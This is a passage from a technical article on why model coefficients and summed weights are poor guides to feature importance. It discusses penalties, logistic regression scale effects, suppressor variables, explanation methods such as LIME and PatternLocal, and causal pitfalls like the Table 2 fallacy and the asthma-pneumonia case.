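A penalty on the weights narrows the choice of split. Weight decay, also called ridge or an L2 penalty, allows only the equal split (1, 1), which has the smallest sum of squares. An L1 penalty, or lasso, penalizes the sum of absolute values. That sum is 2 for every split without a negative weight, so L1 rules out (5, −3) but allows (2, 0), (1, 1) and everything between them. Both penalties shrink the total slightly below 2.

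Coefficients are not a safe guide to importance under either an L1 or an L2 penalty. If a data set contains ten copies of an input with a total weight of about 2, L2 gives each copy about 0.2. A single unrelated input with a coefficient of 0.5 then ranks above all ten, although together they move the prediction four times as far. When inputs are nearly identical, L1 tends to keep one and drop the rest, and a small change in the sample can affect which one it keeps.

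Penalties also bring back the problem of units, as the earlier example of kilometres and metres showed for weight decay. If $x_2$ were the same length as $x_1$ but in millimetres instead of metres, lasso would choose $x_2$ only because of its unit. So glmnet, a widely used program for penalised regression, standardises the inputs by default before it fits the model. Himmelstein and Lizee read its source code and found that it then converts the coefficients back to the original units. The coefficients glmnet reports are therefore raw, and ranking them by standardised size requires multiplying each one by the standard deviation of its input.

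Real inputs are rarely exact copies, but strong correlation has a similar effect. Suppose two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, with 100 cases and a noise standard deviation of 1. Without a penalty, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.71, while that of their sum is only 0.10. The data therefore give a precise estimate of the combined effect but not of how it is divided between the two inputs. Reporting one figure for the group avoids this problem, provided it is clear which inputs belong together.

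The coefficients describe their own models correctly. Setting $x_1$ to zero changes the prediction of the (2, 0) model by $2x_1$, that of the (1, 1) model by $x_1$ and that of the (5, −3) model by $5x_1$, so the three models depend on $x_1$ to different degrees. But it is a mistake to treat the size of a coefficient as a fact about the data.

### Log-odds and odds ratios

Logistic regression adds further difficulties because its coefficients apply to log-odds instead of the outcome itself. The odds of an outcome with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.5 gives odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Raising an input by one unit adds its coefficient $b$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by $e^b$, called the odds ratio. For the grade average in Williams's example, the odds ratio is $e^{2.826}$, or about 16.9.

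An odds ratio of 16.9 multiplies the odds of an A by 16.9, not the probability. A student with a 50% chance of an A would move to 94%, one with a 1% chance to about 15%, and one with a 90% chance to 99%. The same coefficient therefore changes the probability by 44, 14 or 9 percentage points, depending on the student's starting probability.

A logistic regression coefficient sometimes has no finite best value. If every student taught by a new method got an A and no other student did, a larger coefficient would always fit better, and the reported value would depend on when the program stopped. *Regression and other stories* (2026) discusses this problem, called separation, and correlated inputs as reasons why the data may fail to determine a logistic regression. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*,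 recommend scaling the inputs and then adding a prior distribution that makes very large coefficients unlikely. This penalty keeps the estimates finite, but their size then depends partly on the prior.

### Adding an unrelated input

Adding an input that is uncorrelated with the others doesn't change their coefficients in linear regression, but it can change them considerably in logistic regression. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility, and two groups of equal size are enough to show it. Half of each group has some feature, so the feature is unrelated to group membership.

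| | Probability without the feature | Probability with it | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| Group B | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| Both together | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 in each group but 5.4 in the two combined. A regression that includes group membership gives the feature a coefficient of 2.20, and one that leaves it out gives 1.69. Neither figure is biased. They differ because odds ratios don't average across groups in the simple way that probabilities do.

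In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients between Models*, Williams (2012) built a data set of 500 cases in which the effect is much larger. Its two inputs have a correlation of 0.0000.

| | Coefficient alone | Coefficient together | Average marginal effect alone | Average marginal effect together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.739 | 1.789 | 0.132 | 0.139 |
| $x_2$ | 0.489 | 1.173 | 0.087 | 0.091 |

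Both coefficients more than double when the inputs enter the model together, but the average marginal effect, the average change in probability per unit of the input, barely changes. Neither input is a suppressor variable, one that helps by cancelling noise in the other, because the two are uncorrelated. In a linear regression, such a large increase in the coefficients would suggest suppression.

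Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, explains the jump with a hidden scale. Imagine that each person has an unobserved propensity, and that the outcome is a yes when the propensity is above zero. The propensity is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an error. Nobody can observe its units, so logistic regression fixes them by setting the variance of the error to 3.29. Leaving out an input moves its effect into the error, which really has a larger variance then. The model still sets that variance to 3.29, so it has to shrink every remaining coefficient. If the omitted $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$, the coefficient of $x_1$ becomes approximately

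$$b_1 = \beta_1\sqrt{\frac{3.29}{3.29+\beta_2^2\operatorname{var}(x_2)}},$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the coefficients in the full model. For Williams's data this gives 0.82, fairly close to the actual 0.74. Mood ran 1,000 simulations with a true $\beta_1$ of 1 and an omitted input with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate was 0.95 when $\beta_2$ was 0.5, 0.84 when it was 1 and 0.61 when it was 2.

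Omitted inputs that are unrelated to the included ones shrink all the coefficients of a logistic regression by about the same factor, so, as Mood notes, they don't affect which input has the largest effect within that model. They therefore don't change the ranking of its inputs, but they can distort comparisons between models with different inputs, or between groups, countries or years. If the coefficient of school grades is larger in one country than in another, grades may matter more there, or the other inputs may predict the outcome better there.

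It is less clear how much harm this does in practice. Williams easily found dozens of papers that compared coefficients across such models, but his own attempts with real data raised no major concerns. In one study of 6,731 students, the coefficient for race shrank from −0.507 to −0.483 when the researcher added other inputs, an apparent drop of 0.024. Williams applied a correction by Karlson, Holm and Breen, which separates a change of scale from a real change, and the drop became 0.089. The correction adds to the smaller model only the part of the new inputs that is unrelated to race, so that both models have the same error variance. On the 500 constructed cases, the correction finds no change in the effect of $x_1$.

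*Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do* (Buis, 2015) defends the ordinary use of odds ratios against Mood's criticism. The disagreement depends largely on what a coefficient is supposed to estimate. If it estimates an effect on a hidden propensity, the propensity's unknown scale is a serious problem. But odds, the number of yeses per no, have a meaning without any propensity. In the table of two groups, the odds ratio is correctly 9 within each group and 5.4 in the population, and Mood agrees that neither kind of estimate is inherently wrong. It is a mistake to treat the difference between them as evidence that the feature's effect changed.

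### Size and statistical significance

A large coefficient can be more uncertain than a small one. Williams (2022) also regresses the body weight of 10,337 people on height, age, sex and race. The coefficient for age is 0.12 kilograms per year, with a t-statistic of 15.7. The coefficient for being female is −1.54 kilograms, about twelve times as large, but its t-statistic is only −4.1. Sex therefore ranks above age by raw size but below it by t-statistic.

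Significance depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the effect. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 100 times as many cases, the same coefficient has a t-statistic ten times as large. A trivial effect can therefore be highly significant in a large enough sample. In the small sample of 32 students, the coefficient for the new teaching method is significant at the usual 5% level, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 4.47, or odds ratios from 1.3 to 87. The method's effect could be modest or enormous.

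This is consistent with Hess's result. All inputs in one regression share the same sample, so their t-statistics can rank them by their corrected effects. But one can infer little about the size of an effect from a single t-statistic without knowing the number of cases.

### Several classes

Models that choose among more than two classes usually have one weight per class for each feature, so the score is again a sum. The model first computes a total $z_c$ for each class $c$ and then converts the totals into probabilities with the softmax function:

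$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Adding the same number $a$ to the weight of feature $x$ in every class leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each class's total changes by $ax$, so the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax are multiplied by $e^{ax}$, which cancels. For example, if a feature has weights (1, 0, −1) in three classes, their absolute values sum to 2. Adding 5 to each weight gives (6, 5, 4), with a sum of 15, but the two models make the same predictions. Only the differences between the weights affect the predictions, so the summed score is undefined until some further rule fixes the weights.

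One such rule is to choose a reference class and set its weights to zero. A penalty also works, because it selects the shift that makes the weights smallest. An L2 penalty shifts each feature's weights so that their mean is zero, and an L1 penalty shifts them so that their median is zero. These rules can rank features differently. For example, if feature A has the weights (1, 0, −1) and feature B has (0, 1.8, 0), the L1 shift gives summed absolute weights of 2 for A and 1.8 for B, while the L2 shift gives 2 for A and 2.4 for B.

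| Rule | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| First class as reference | 3 | 1.8 |
| Second class as reference | 2 | 3.6 |
| Third class as reference | 3 | 1.8 |
| L1 penalty | 2 | 1.8 |
| L2 penalty | 2 | 2.4 |

(The figures for the penalties ignore the slight shrinking of the differences between weights.) B ranks first with the second class as reference or with an L2 penalty, and A ranks first under the other three rules. Analysts usually choose the reference class for convenience, and that choice shouldn't decide which feature is important.

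The same freedom exists in the last layer of any network that ends in a softmax. Without a penalty, plain gradient descent never removes it, because the updates to a feature's weights sum to zero across the classes. The sum of those weights therefore keeps its random starting value. The effect is usually smaller than the jump from 2 to 15, because starting weights are usually small. Subtracting each feature's average weight across classes before computing the score removes the arbitrary part, but this is still a choice that affects the ranking, as feature B shows.

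### Marginal effects and shares of variance

Average marginal effects avoid the hidden scale of logistic regression by measuring changes in probability. The slope of the probability with respect to input $j$ is $b_jp(1-p)$, and averaging it over the cases gives

$$\text{AME}_j = b_j\operatorname{avg}\big(p(1-p)\big).$$

In one of Mood's examples, adding an unrelated input raises a coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but barely changes the average marginal effect, which goes from 0.143 to 0.142. The averaging is essential, because the slope for one case with average inputs, which many researchers compute instead, rises from 0.157 to 0.251 in the same example. In another example, where the outcome occurs in only 14% of cases, the slope at the average falls from 0.076 to 0.044 even though the coefficient rises. Mood (2017) reports in *Logistic regression: Uncovering unobserved heterogeneity* that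 researchers have widely changed how they present such results since the earlier article.

However, average marginal effects don't help rank the inputs of a single logistic regression. The formula multiplies every coefficient by the same average, so the order stays the same unless the model contains interactions or nonlinear terms. The effects also depend on each input's units, so measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres still changes the size of its effect. And they are averages over a population, which may include few people whose own probability would change by that amount.

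In *Average predictive comparisons for models with nonlinearity, interactions, and variance components*, Gelman and Pardoe extend the idea to models in general. In a linear regression without interactions, their measure equals the coefficient. In other models it depends on the values of the inputs, so one has to choose a population to average over. Averaging can also hide an effect. In the earlier example of a plant that grows best at a moderate temperature, the positive slopes below that temperature could cancel the negative ones above it, making the average effect zero.

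Another approach divides the explained variance among the inputs. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the division is unique, and each input's share is the square of its fully standardised coefficient. Williams's 500 cases also include a continuous outcome whose correlation with each input is 0.667. Each input therefore explains 44% of the variance, and 11% remains unexplained. The raw coefficients in a linear regression would still differ, at 1 and 0.67, because $x_2$ has the larger spread.

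When inputs are correlated, the variance they explain together cannot be divided among them in a unique way. Suppose that two inputs each have a correlation of 0.8 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other. Together they explain 67% of the variance. Whichever enters the model first explains 64%, which leaves 3% for the other. A common solution is to average over all possible orders, which gives each input about 34%. This is fair in that it treats similar inputs alike, but it requires fitting a model for every subset of the inputs. With 20 inputs there are more than a million subsets, so larger problems need approximations.

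The averaged share also doesn't measure how much the model relies on an input. In the example with the exact copy, whichever input enters first explains everything and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each half of the credit. The input $x_2$ gets half even in the model with weights (2, 0), which doesn't use it. Like standardised coefficients, shares of variance also depend on the spread of the inputs in the sample. For logistic regression, there are several competing substitutes for explained variance, and researchers don't agree on which to divide.

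## Why can a feature unrelated to the target receive a large weight?

A model can use one input to remove noise from another. The input that removes the noise may carry no information about the target on its own, but the predictions would be worse without it, so training gives it a large weight. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

Two inputs are enough for an example. Let the target be a signal $s$, let $d$ be a disturbance that is independent of $s$, and let the inputs be

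$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The weights $(1, -1)$ predict the target perfectly, because $x_1 - x_2 = s$, and no other weights do. The model has one output, so both inputs have a summed absolute weight score of 1, although $x_2$ is independent of the target. If $s$ and $d$ have mean 0 and variance 1, the lowest possible average squared errors are:

| Inputs used | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
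| $x_2$ alone | 1 |
| $x_1$ alone | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

On its own, $x_2$ is no better than always guessing the average. Added to $x_1$, it removes all the remaining error.

Suppressors are probably common in real data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can diagnose the disease better if it adjusts for age. In pictures, a watermark that overlaps the object can also be a suppressor. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that the best model may then subtract the watermark from the object.

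Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a glucose test for diabetes on a patient who ate breakfast against the doctor's orders. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated. With the numbers Martin and Haufe chose, the log-odds of diabetes work out to

$$-43.7 + 0.4\,(\text{glucose}) - 0.16\,(\text{carbohydrates}).$$

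The negative coefficient for carbohydrates applies to patients with the same glucose reading. Among them, a patient who ate a bigger breakfast is less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast explains part of the reading. The coefficient doesn't show that a big breakfast goes with a lower risk of diabetes overall. Carbohydrates still get a large weight after standardising, with coefficients of 8.0 for glucose and −4.0 for carbohydrates.

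Training need not shrink such a weight. In the analysis by Beneventano and colleagues, the weight of an irrelevant input shrinks if the input is uncorrelated with both the target and the relevant inputs, but a suppressor is correlated with a relevant input. A lasso penalty can remove the suppressor, but it also shrinks the weight of the relevant input. If training minimises half the average squared error plus $\mu(|w_1| + |w_2|)$, the best weights in the two-input example are $1 - 2\mu$ and $-1 + 3\mu$. The weight of $x_2$ reaches zero at $\mu = 1/3$, where the weight of $x_1$ is also down to 1/3.

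A suppressor can even rank first. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the suppressor has a weight of 0.90 and the informative input has a weight of 0.44 (printed as 0.42). This gap comes from the units, because the suppressor varies little. After standardising, the informative input has the larger weight, 0.62 against 0.35. But standardising does not always put the informative inputs first. Suppose that the target is $s$, that ten sensors each record $s + d$ with their own small errors, and that an eleventh records only $d$. The best weights are close to 0.1 for each of the ten and −1 for the eleventh. Standardised, they are about 0.14 and −1, so the only input that is independent of the target has seven times the absolute weight of any other.

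### Filters and patterns

Brain imaging researchers often face this problem because each sensor picks up a mixture of many sources. For example, a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region may also need a probe in an unaffected region to cancel noise. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) summarises and extends it.

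The remedy separates two lists of numbers. A filter is the list of weights $\mathbf{w}$ with which a model extracts the signal from the inputs, so its output is $\hat s = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x}$. A pattern $\mathbf{a}$ describes how the signal shows up in the inputs: the entry for an input is the amount by which that input tends to rise when the signal rises by one. For a linear model with one output, the conversion is

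$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}{\operatorname{var}(\hat s)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. It has the variance of each input on its diagonal and the covariances between inputs elsewhere. The product $\Sigma\mathbf{w}$ lists the covariance of each input with the model's output.

In the two-input example, $x_1$ has a variance of 2 because it is the sum of two independent terms, $x_2$ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1 because they share $d$. The output is $s$, with a variance of 1, so

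$$\mathbf{a} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern is correct: the signal appears in $x_1$ and is absent from $x_2$.

We could not have learned this from the weights alone. Suppose instead that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each with variance 1, and that the target is $x_1 - x_2$. The best weights are again $(1, -1)$, but now both inputs are associated with the target, and the pattern is $(0.5, -0.5)$. The two models are identical, so their summed scores are too. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a linear model, which many consider easy to interpret, has no clear interpretation without knowledge of the data.

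One possible remedy is whitening, which transforms the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether this reduces the importance that explanation methods give to suppressors. In the two-input example, whether it does depends on the whitening method. Subtracting from $x_1$ the part that $x_2$ predicts leaves $s$ and $d$ as the new inputs, with weights 1 and 0. Subtracting from $x_2$ the part that $x_1$ predicts gives weights of 0.71 and −0.71 after rescaling, and a symmetric method gives 0.89 and −0.45. Whitening also mixes the inputs, so a weight may no longer correspond to a single original input.

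### Which explanation methods credit a suppressor?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested many explanation methods on artificial pictures of 8 by 8 pixels. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 pictures at each of five signal strengths. The class of a picture affects two patches, in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class affects the upper left patch and one in the upper right corner, and correlated noise covers all the pixels. The upper right patch therefore holds no information about the class, but a model can use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left patch.

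The researchers trained logistic regressions on 800 pictures from each data set, and the models were almost always right at the highest signal strength. They then compared each method's absolute importance scores with the set of pixels that the class affects. Their main measure is the chance that a pixel in this set outranks one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1.

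The pattern came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. So did FIRM, which measures how much the model's average output varies with one input, and two extensions of the pattern to neural networks. LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single case and uses its weights, levelled off near 0.6. Two methods that shuffle one pixel at a time did no better. The model's own weights marked the upper right corner as important even when the signal was strong. In a harder version without the lower left patch, the models had to depend more on the suppressors, and the failures got worse.

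These results should be interpreted carefully because the benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class, while shuffling measures how much the model relies on the pixel. If the model uses the upper right corner, a shuffling method that marks the corner as important describes the model correctly but still loses points.

The theoretical analysis by Wilming and colleagues makes the same comparison with formulas instead of simulations. The target is −1 or 1 and affects only $x_1$. Both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of $c$. The best weights are proportional to 1 and $-c\sigma_1/\sigma_2$, so $x_2$ receives a weight whenever the noise is correlated. With $c = 0.8$, $\sigma_1^2 = 0.8$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 0.5$, their formulas give these values:

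| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Rise in squared error after setting the weight to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the input | 1.91 | 0.51 |

The model relies on $x_2$ only about a quarter as much as on $x_1$, although their weights are practically equal. The weight overstates the suppressor's importance here, even as a measure of reliance.

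LIME also gives $x_2$ a nonzero value, as do integrated gradients (which add up the slope of the output along a path to the case) and counterfactual explanations (which look for the smallest change that flips a decision). The pattern and FIRM give it exactly zero, which Wilming and colleagues attribute to these methods' use of correlations in the training data. But using correlations does not guarantee a value of zero. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging over the orders in which one could add them, and even the version that takes correlations into account gives $x_2$ a nonzero value.

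Averaging each feature's contribution to the explained variance over all orders, as in the previous section, also credits the suppressor. In the example with $s$ and $d$, $x_1$ alone explains half the variance, $x_2$ alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. Averaged over the two orders, $x_1$ contributes 75% and $x_2$ contributes 25%.

### Patterns for non-linear models

A single covariance matrix is not enough for a model whose weights effectively change from case to case. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example with two signals and one disturbance:

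$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d.$$

The target is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The best model computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, whose slopes with respect to $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are $s_2$, $s_1$ and $s_1 - s_2$. When $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = -1$, these slopes are −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor $x_3$ has the steepest slope.

PatternLocal first fits a linear model around the case, as LIME does. It then takes the training cases near that case and computes the covariance of each input with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output (plus a small constant for stability). The result is a pattern for one neighbourhood. In a simulation of the example with 2,500 cases, PatternLocal gave $x_3$ almost no importance, while LIME and the plain slopes gave it considerable importance.

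The size of the neighbourhood matters more than their proof suggests. The proof assumes that the covariances near a case are the same as in the whole data set, but concentrating on nearby cases changes them. In the linear two-input example, if $s$ and $d$ are normally distributed and the cases have weights that fall off along a bell curve of width $h$, the pattern becomes proportional to

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{h^2},\; -\frac{1}{h^2}\right).$$

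With $h = 3$, the suppressor gets a tenth of the importance of $x_1$, and with $h = 1$ it gets half. In a very small neighbourhood, the pattern is the same as the original weights, so the correction has no effect.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 artificial pictures per task, with T- and L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. It did clearly better than the other explanation methods on the two non-linear tasks. But when the blocks could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge detectors did as well or better. These detectors ignore the model, but they could find the blocks by their sharp edges.

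The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are mixed. The table shows how far one would have to move the importance to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower values are better.

| Method | All regions | Only regions with importance above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 |
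| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 |

With all regions included, PatternLocal beat only LIME among the eight other methods. It ranked first when the researchers kept only the most important regions, which they consider closer to how people use such maps. Even then, on average, 83% of the importance it assigned fell outside the lesions, compared with 54% for integrated gradients, whose results varied far more from scan to scan.

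The researchers also tuned the methods' settings, including the neighbourhood size for PatternLocal, by comparing explanations with the known truth on separate pictures. Users can't do this with real scans, because they don't know the truth and need the explanation to reveal it. The results therefore show what the method can achieve with good settings, which users may find hard to choose.

### What should an explanation credit?

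Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should give any importance to a suppressor. In their benchmark, Wilming and colleagues treat association with the target as necessary for importance. Haufe and colleagues defend this condition by pointing to how people use explanations. A doctor may reject a good model because it gives great importance to an unrelated feature, and a scientist may announce a nonexistent link between a gene and a disease.

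In a hiring model, a weight on sex may give one sex an advantage, or it may cancel out a difference between the sexes in another input, making the model's output independent of sex. The absolute weight is the same in either case.

The opposing view is that an explanation of a model should describe the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines attribution as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the features, without requiring that each feature be associated with the target. For example, when $s = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, and the model predicts $3 - 2 = 1$. An explanation that gives $x_2$ a contribution of zero has to account for the −2 in some other way.

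The dispute depends partly on what it means to change $x_2$. When the disturbance rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same, but if only the sensor for $x_2$ is wrong by 1, the output is also wrong by 1. Haufe and colleagues are right that the finished model is insensitive to the disturbance, but an engineer who has to keep the sensors working needs to know that the model depends on $x_2$. Anyone choosing inputs needs to know this too, because dropping $x_2$ raises the error from 0 to 0.5 even after retraining. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer pruning unused features needs to know every feature the model uses.

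The pattern has the opposite weakness, since it can assign importance to an input that the model does not use. If we add a third input $x_3 = s + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with variance 1, its best weight is zero because the model already recovers $s$ perfectly from the other two inputs.

| Input | Weight | Rise in error when set to zero | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
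| $x_2$ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pattern gives $x_3$ the same importance as $x_1$, although deleting $x_3$ would not change any prediction. The missing scarves in the household example would also get a large entry, because they go missing on the cold days when the model predicts high gas use.

The pattern can also have a nonzero entry for a feature that the model ignores and that is independent of the target. Suppose $x_2$ is such a feature, and the model predicts $x_1/2$, the best prediction from $x_1$ alone. Its output contains some of the disturbance, so it is correlated with $x_2$, and the pattern is $(2, 1)$. The pattern is reliably zero for suppressors only if the model has removed the disturbance from its output. Using the covariance with the target instead would give zero for $x_2$, but that covariance describes only the data and does not depend on the model.

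Association can also miss inputs that are informative only in combination, as Martin and Haufe point out. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product, then neither input alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it. (Martin and Haufe use the values 0 and 1, for which each input does carry some information alone.) A rule that credits only inputs associated with the target would count neither input as important. The benchmark's designers acknowledge that their definition may not suit such cases.

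They also suggest a compromise: credit only inputs that the model uses and that are associated with the target. In the table above, only $x_1$ qualifies. This is a sensible rule for a scientist looking for variables to study further, but it hides the model's dependence on $x_2$. Reporting the rise in error and the association with the target separately avoids this and takes only one more column. The summed absolute weight score can't replace either column. It correctly identifies $x_1$ and $x_2$ as the inputs this model uses, but it ranks them equally and can't show that only one is related to the target.

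## When can a weight be read as a cause?

A weight may suggest that changing a unit would change the model's output, or that changing a feature in reality would change the outcome the model predicts. An experiment on the model can test the first claim. The second needs a causal model of the data (an account of which variables influence which), and the weights alone can't provide one.

### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

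Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model can diagnose the condition from the behaviour, so a treatment that changes the behaviour also changes the diagnosis, but the patient still has the condition. A similar problem arises when a bank tells a rejected applicant what would reverse its decision. A higher salary may raise the model's predicted chance of repayment. Whether it raises the actual chance depends on why people with higher salaries repay more often.

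A researcher can test the claim about the model by setting a unit or an input to a new value, running the rest of the model and recording the output. This needs no assumptions about hidden influences, because the researcher can see every connection and set every value.

Establishing the claim about the world requires a real experiment, such as a randomised trial, or data combined with causal assumptions. Haufe and colleagues cite a result by Karimi and others on advice like the bank's. In general, finding the real changes that would produce a desired result requires complete knowledge of the causal relations among the variables, and observational data can't identify those relations. Karimi and others have also developed methods that work with partial knowledge.

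### Confounders, mediators and the Table 2 fallacy

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly influences. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, use one to discuss whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the following ten years. In words, its arrows are:

- Age influences smoking, HIV infection and stroke.
- Smoking influences HIV infection and stroke.
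- HIV infection influences stroke.

A confounder influences both the variable under study and the outcome. In this diagram, age and smoking confound the effect of HIV on stroke. If people with HIV are older and smoke more, they will have more strokes even if HIV does not cause strokes. A mediator lies on a path from the variable under study to the outcome. HIV mediates part of the effect of smoking, because smoking makes infection more likely and infection affects the risk of stroke.

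A typical study would enter all three inputs into one logistic regression:

$$\text{log-odds of stroke} = b_0 + b_1\,\text{HIV} + b_2\,\text{smoking} + b_3\,\text{age}.$$

If the diagram and the regression are correct, $b_1$ estimates the total effect of HIV. But $b_2$ estimates only a direct effect of smoking, because the regression holds HIV fixed and so blocks the path through it. The age coefficient omits the paths through both smoking and HIV. Medical papers often list such coefficients together in their second table, and interpreting them all as the same kind of effect is called the Table 2 fallacy.

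A linear version with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Let $A$, $S$, $H$ and $R$ be age, smoking, HIV and stroke risk on comparable scales. Apart from independent noise in each equation, suppose that

$$S = A, \qquad H = S + 0.5A, \qquad R = 2H + S + 0.5A.$$

| Input | Coefficient with all three inputs | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 2 | 2 |
| Smoking | 1 | 3 |
| Age | 0.5 | 4.5 |

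Raising smoking by 1 adds 1 to the risk directly and another 2 through HIV. The total effects rank the inputs in the opposite order from the coefficients. Experimenting on the fitted model would not reveal this, because raising the smoking input leaves the HIV input unchanged, so the prediction rises by only 1.

Confounding can also bias some coefficients more than others. Westreich and Greenland add an unmeasured variable $U$ that influences only smoking and stroke. In the linear example, suppose $U$ adds its own value to smoking and twice its value to the risk, and varies as much as the noise in smoking. The regression on the three measured inputs now gives 2 for HIV, 2 for smoking and −0.5 for age. The HIV coefficient is still correct, but the smoking coefficient is twice the direct effect, and age seems to protect against stroke.

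The age coefficient changes sign because the regression compares people who smoke the same amount. Age increases smoking, so an older person who smokes no more than a younger one probably has a lower $U$, and therefore a lower risk. Smoking is a collider here because both age and $U$ influence it, and holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes. The study still has to hold smoking fixed to estimate the effect of HIV correctly.

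Weights on products of inputs have the same problem. If HIV raises the risk more among smokers, a regression can represent the difference with a coefficient for HIV times smoking. Westreich and Greenland point out that $U$ may account for some or all of this difference, so quitting smoking might not change the effect of HIV.

One remedy is to fit a separate regression for each effect. In the example without $U$, a regression on age alone gives age's total effect of 4.5, and a regression on smoking and age gives 3 for smoking. With $U$ present but unmeasured, the first regression still gives the correct effect, but the second gives 4 for smoking. *Reflection on modern methods* also concludes that estimating the effect of a different input generally requires a different model.

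Researchers disagree about whether to interpret the other coefficients. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises against interpreting the coefficients of confounders. Westreich and Greenland allow reading them as direct effects if the model includes everything that confounds those effects. That reading can help researchers who lack data on smoking, who need its direct effect to judge how far off their estimate for HIV may be. But the direct effect of age describes people who grow older while their smoking and HIV status stay fixed, which nobody could arrange.

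Ranking the coefficients of one regression by absolute size can therefore mix total effects, direct effects and numbers that are not effects. Standardising the inputs doesn't fix this, because the inputs in the example are already on comparable scales.

### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Surprisingly, a program that learned simple rules found that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) returned to the project's data and this result.

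The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than other patients. In a talk on the case, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

Invented figures show how treatment can reverse the apparent effect of asthma:

| Patients | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths elsewhere | Deaths overall |
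|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 8% | 20% | 9.2% |
| Without asthma | 10% | 5% | 12% | 11.3% |

Asthma raises the death rate in both places, yet asthmatic patients die at a lower rate overall. A logistic regression with asthma as its only input gives asthma a coefficient of −0.23. Adding treatment as a second input raises it to between 0.5 and 0.6.

Treatment is a mediator in this example. If the two groups are otherwise alike, −0.23 correctly describes the total effect of asthma under the hospitals' existing practice. But the project was meant to change that practice. If a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, the patients would lose the treatment that kept their risk low, and their death rate would rise to 20%.

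The coefficient's negative sign makes the problem easy to notice, because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for these patients. Summing absolute weights removes the sign, so the score would be 0.23 and asthma would look like a modestly important risk factor.

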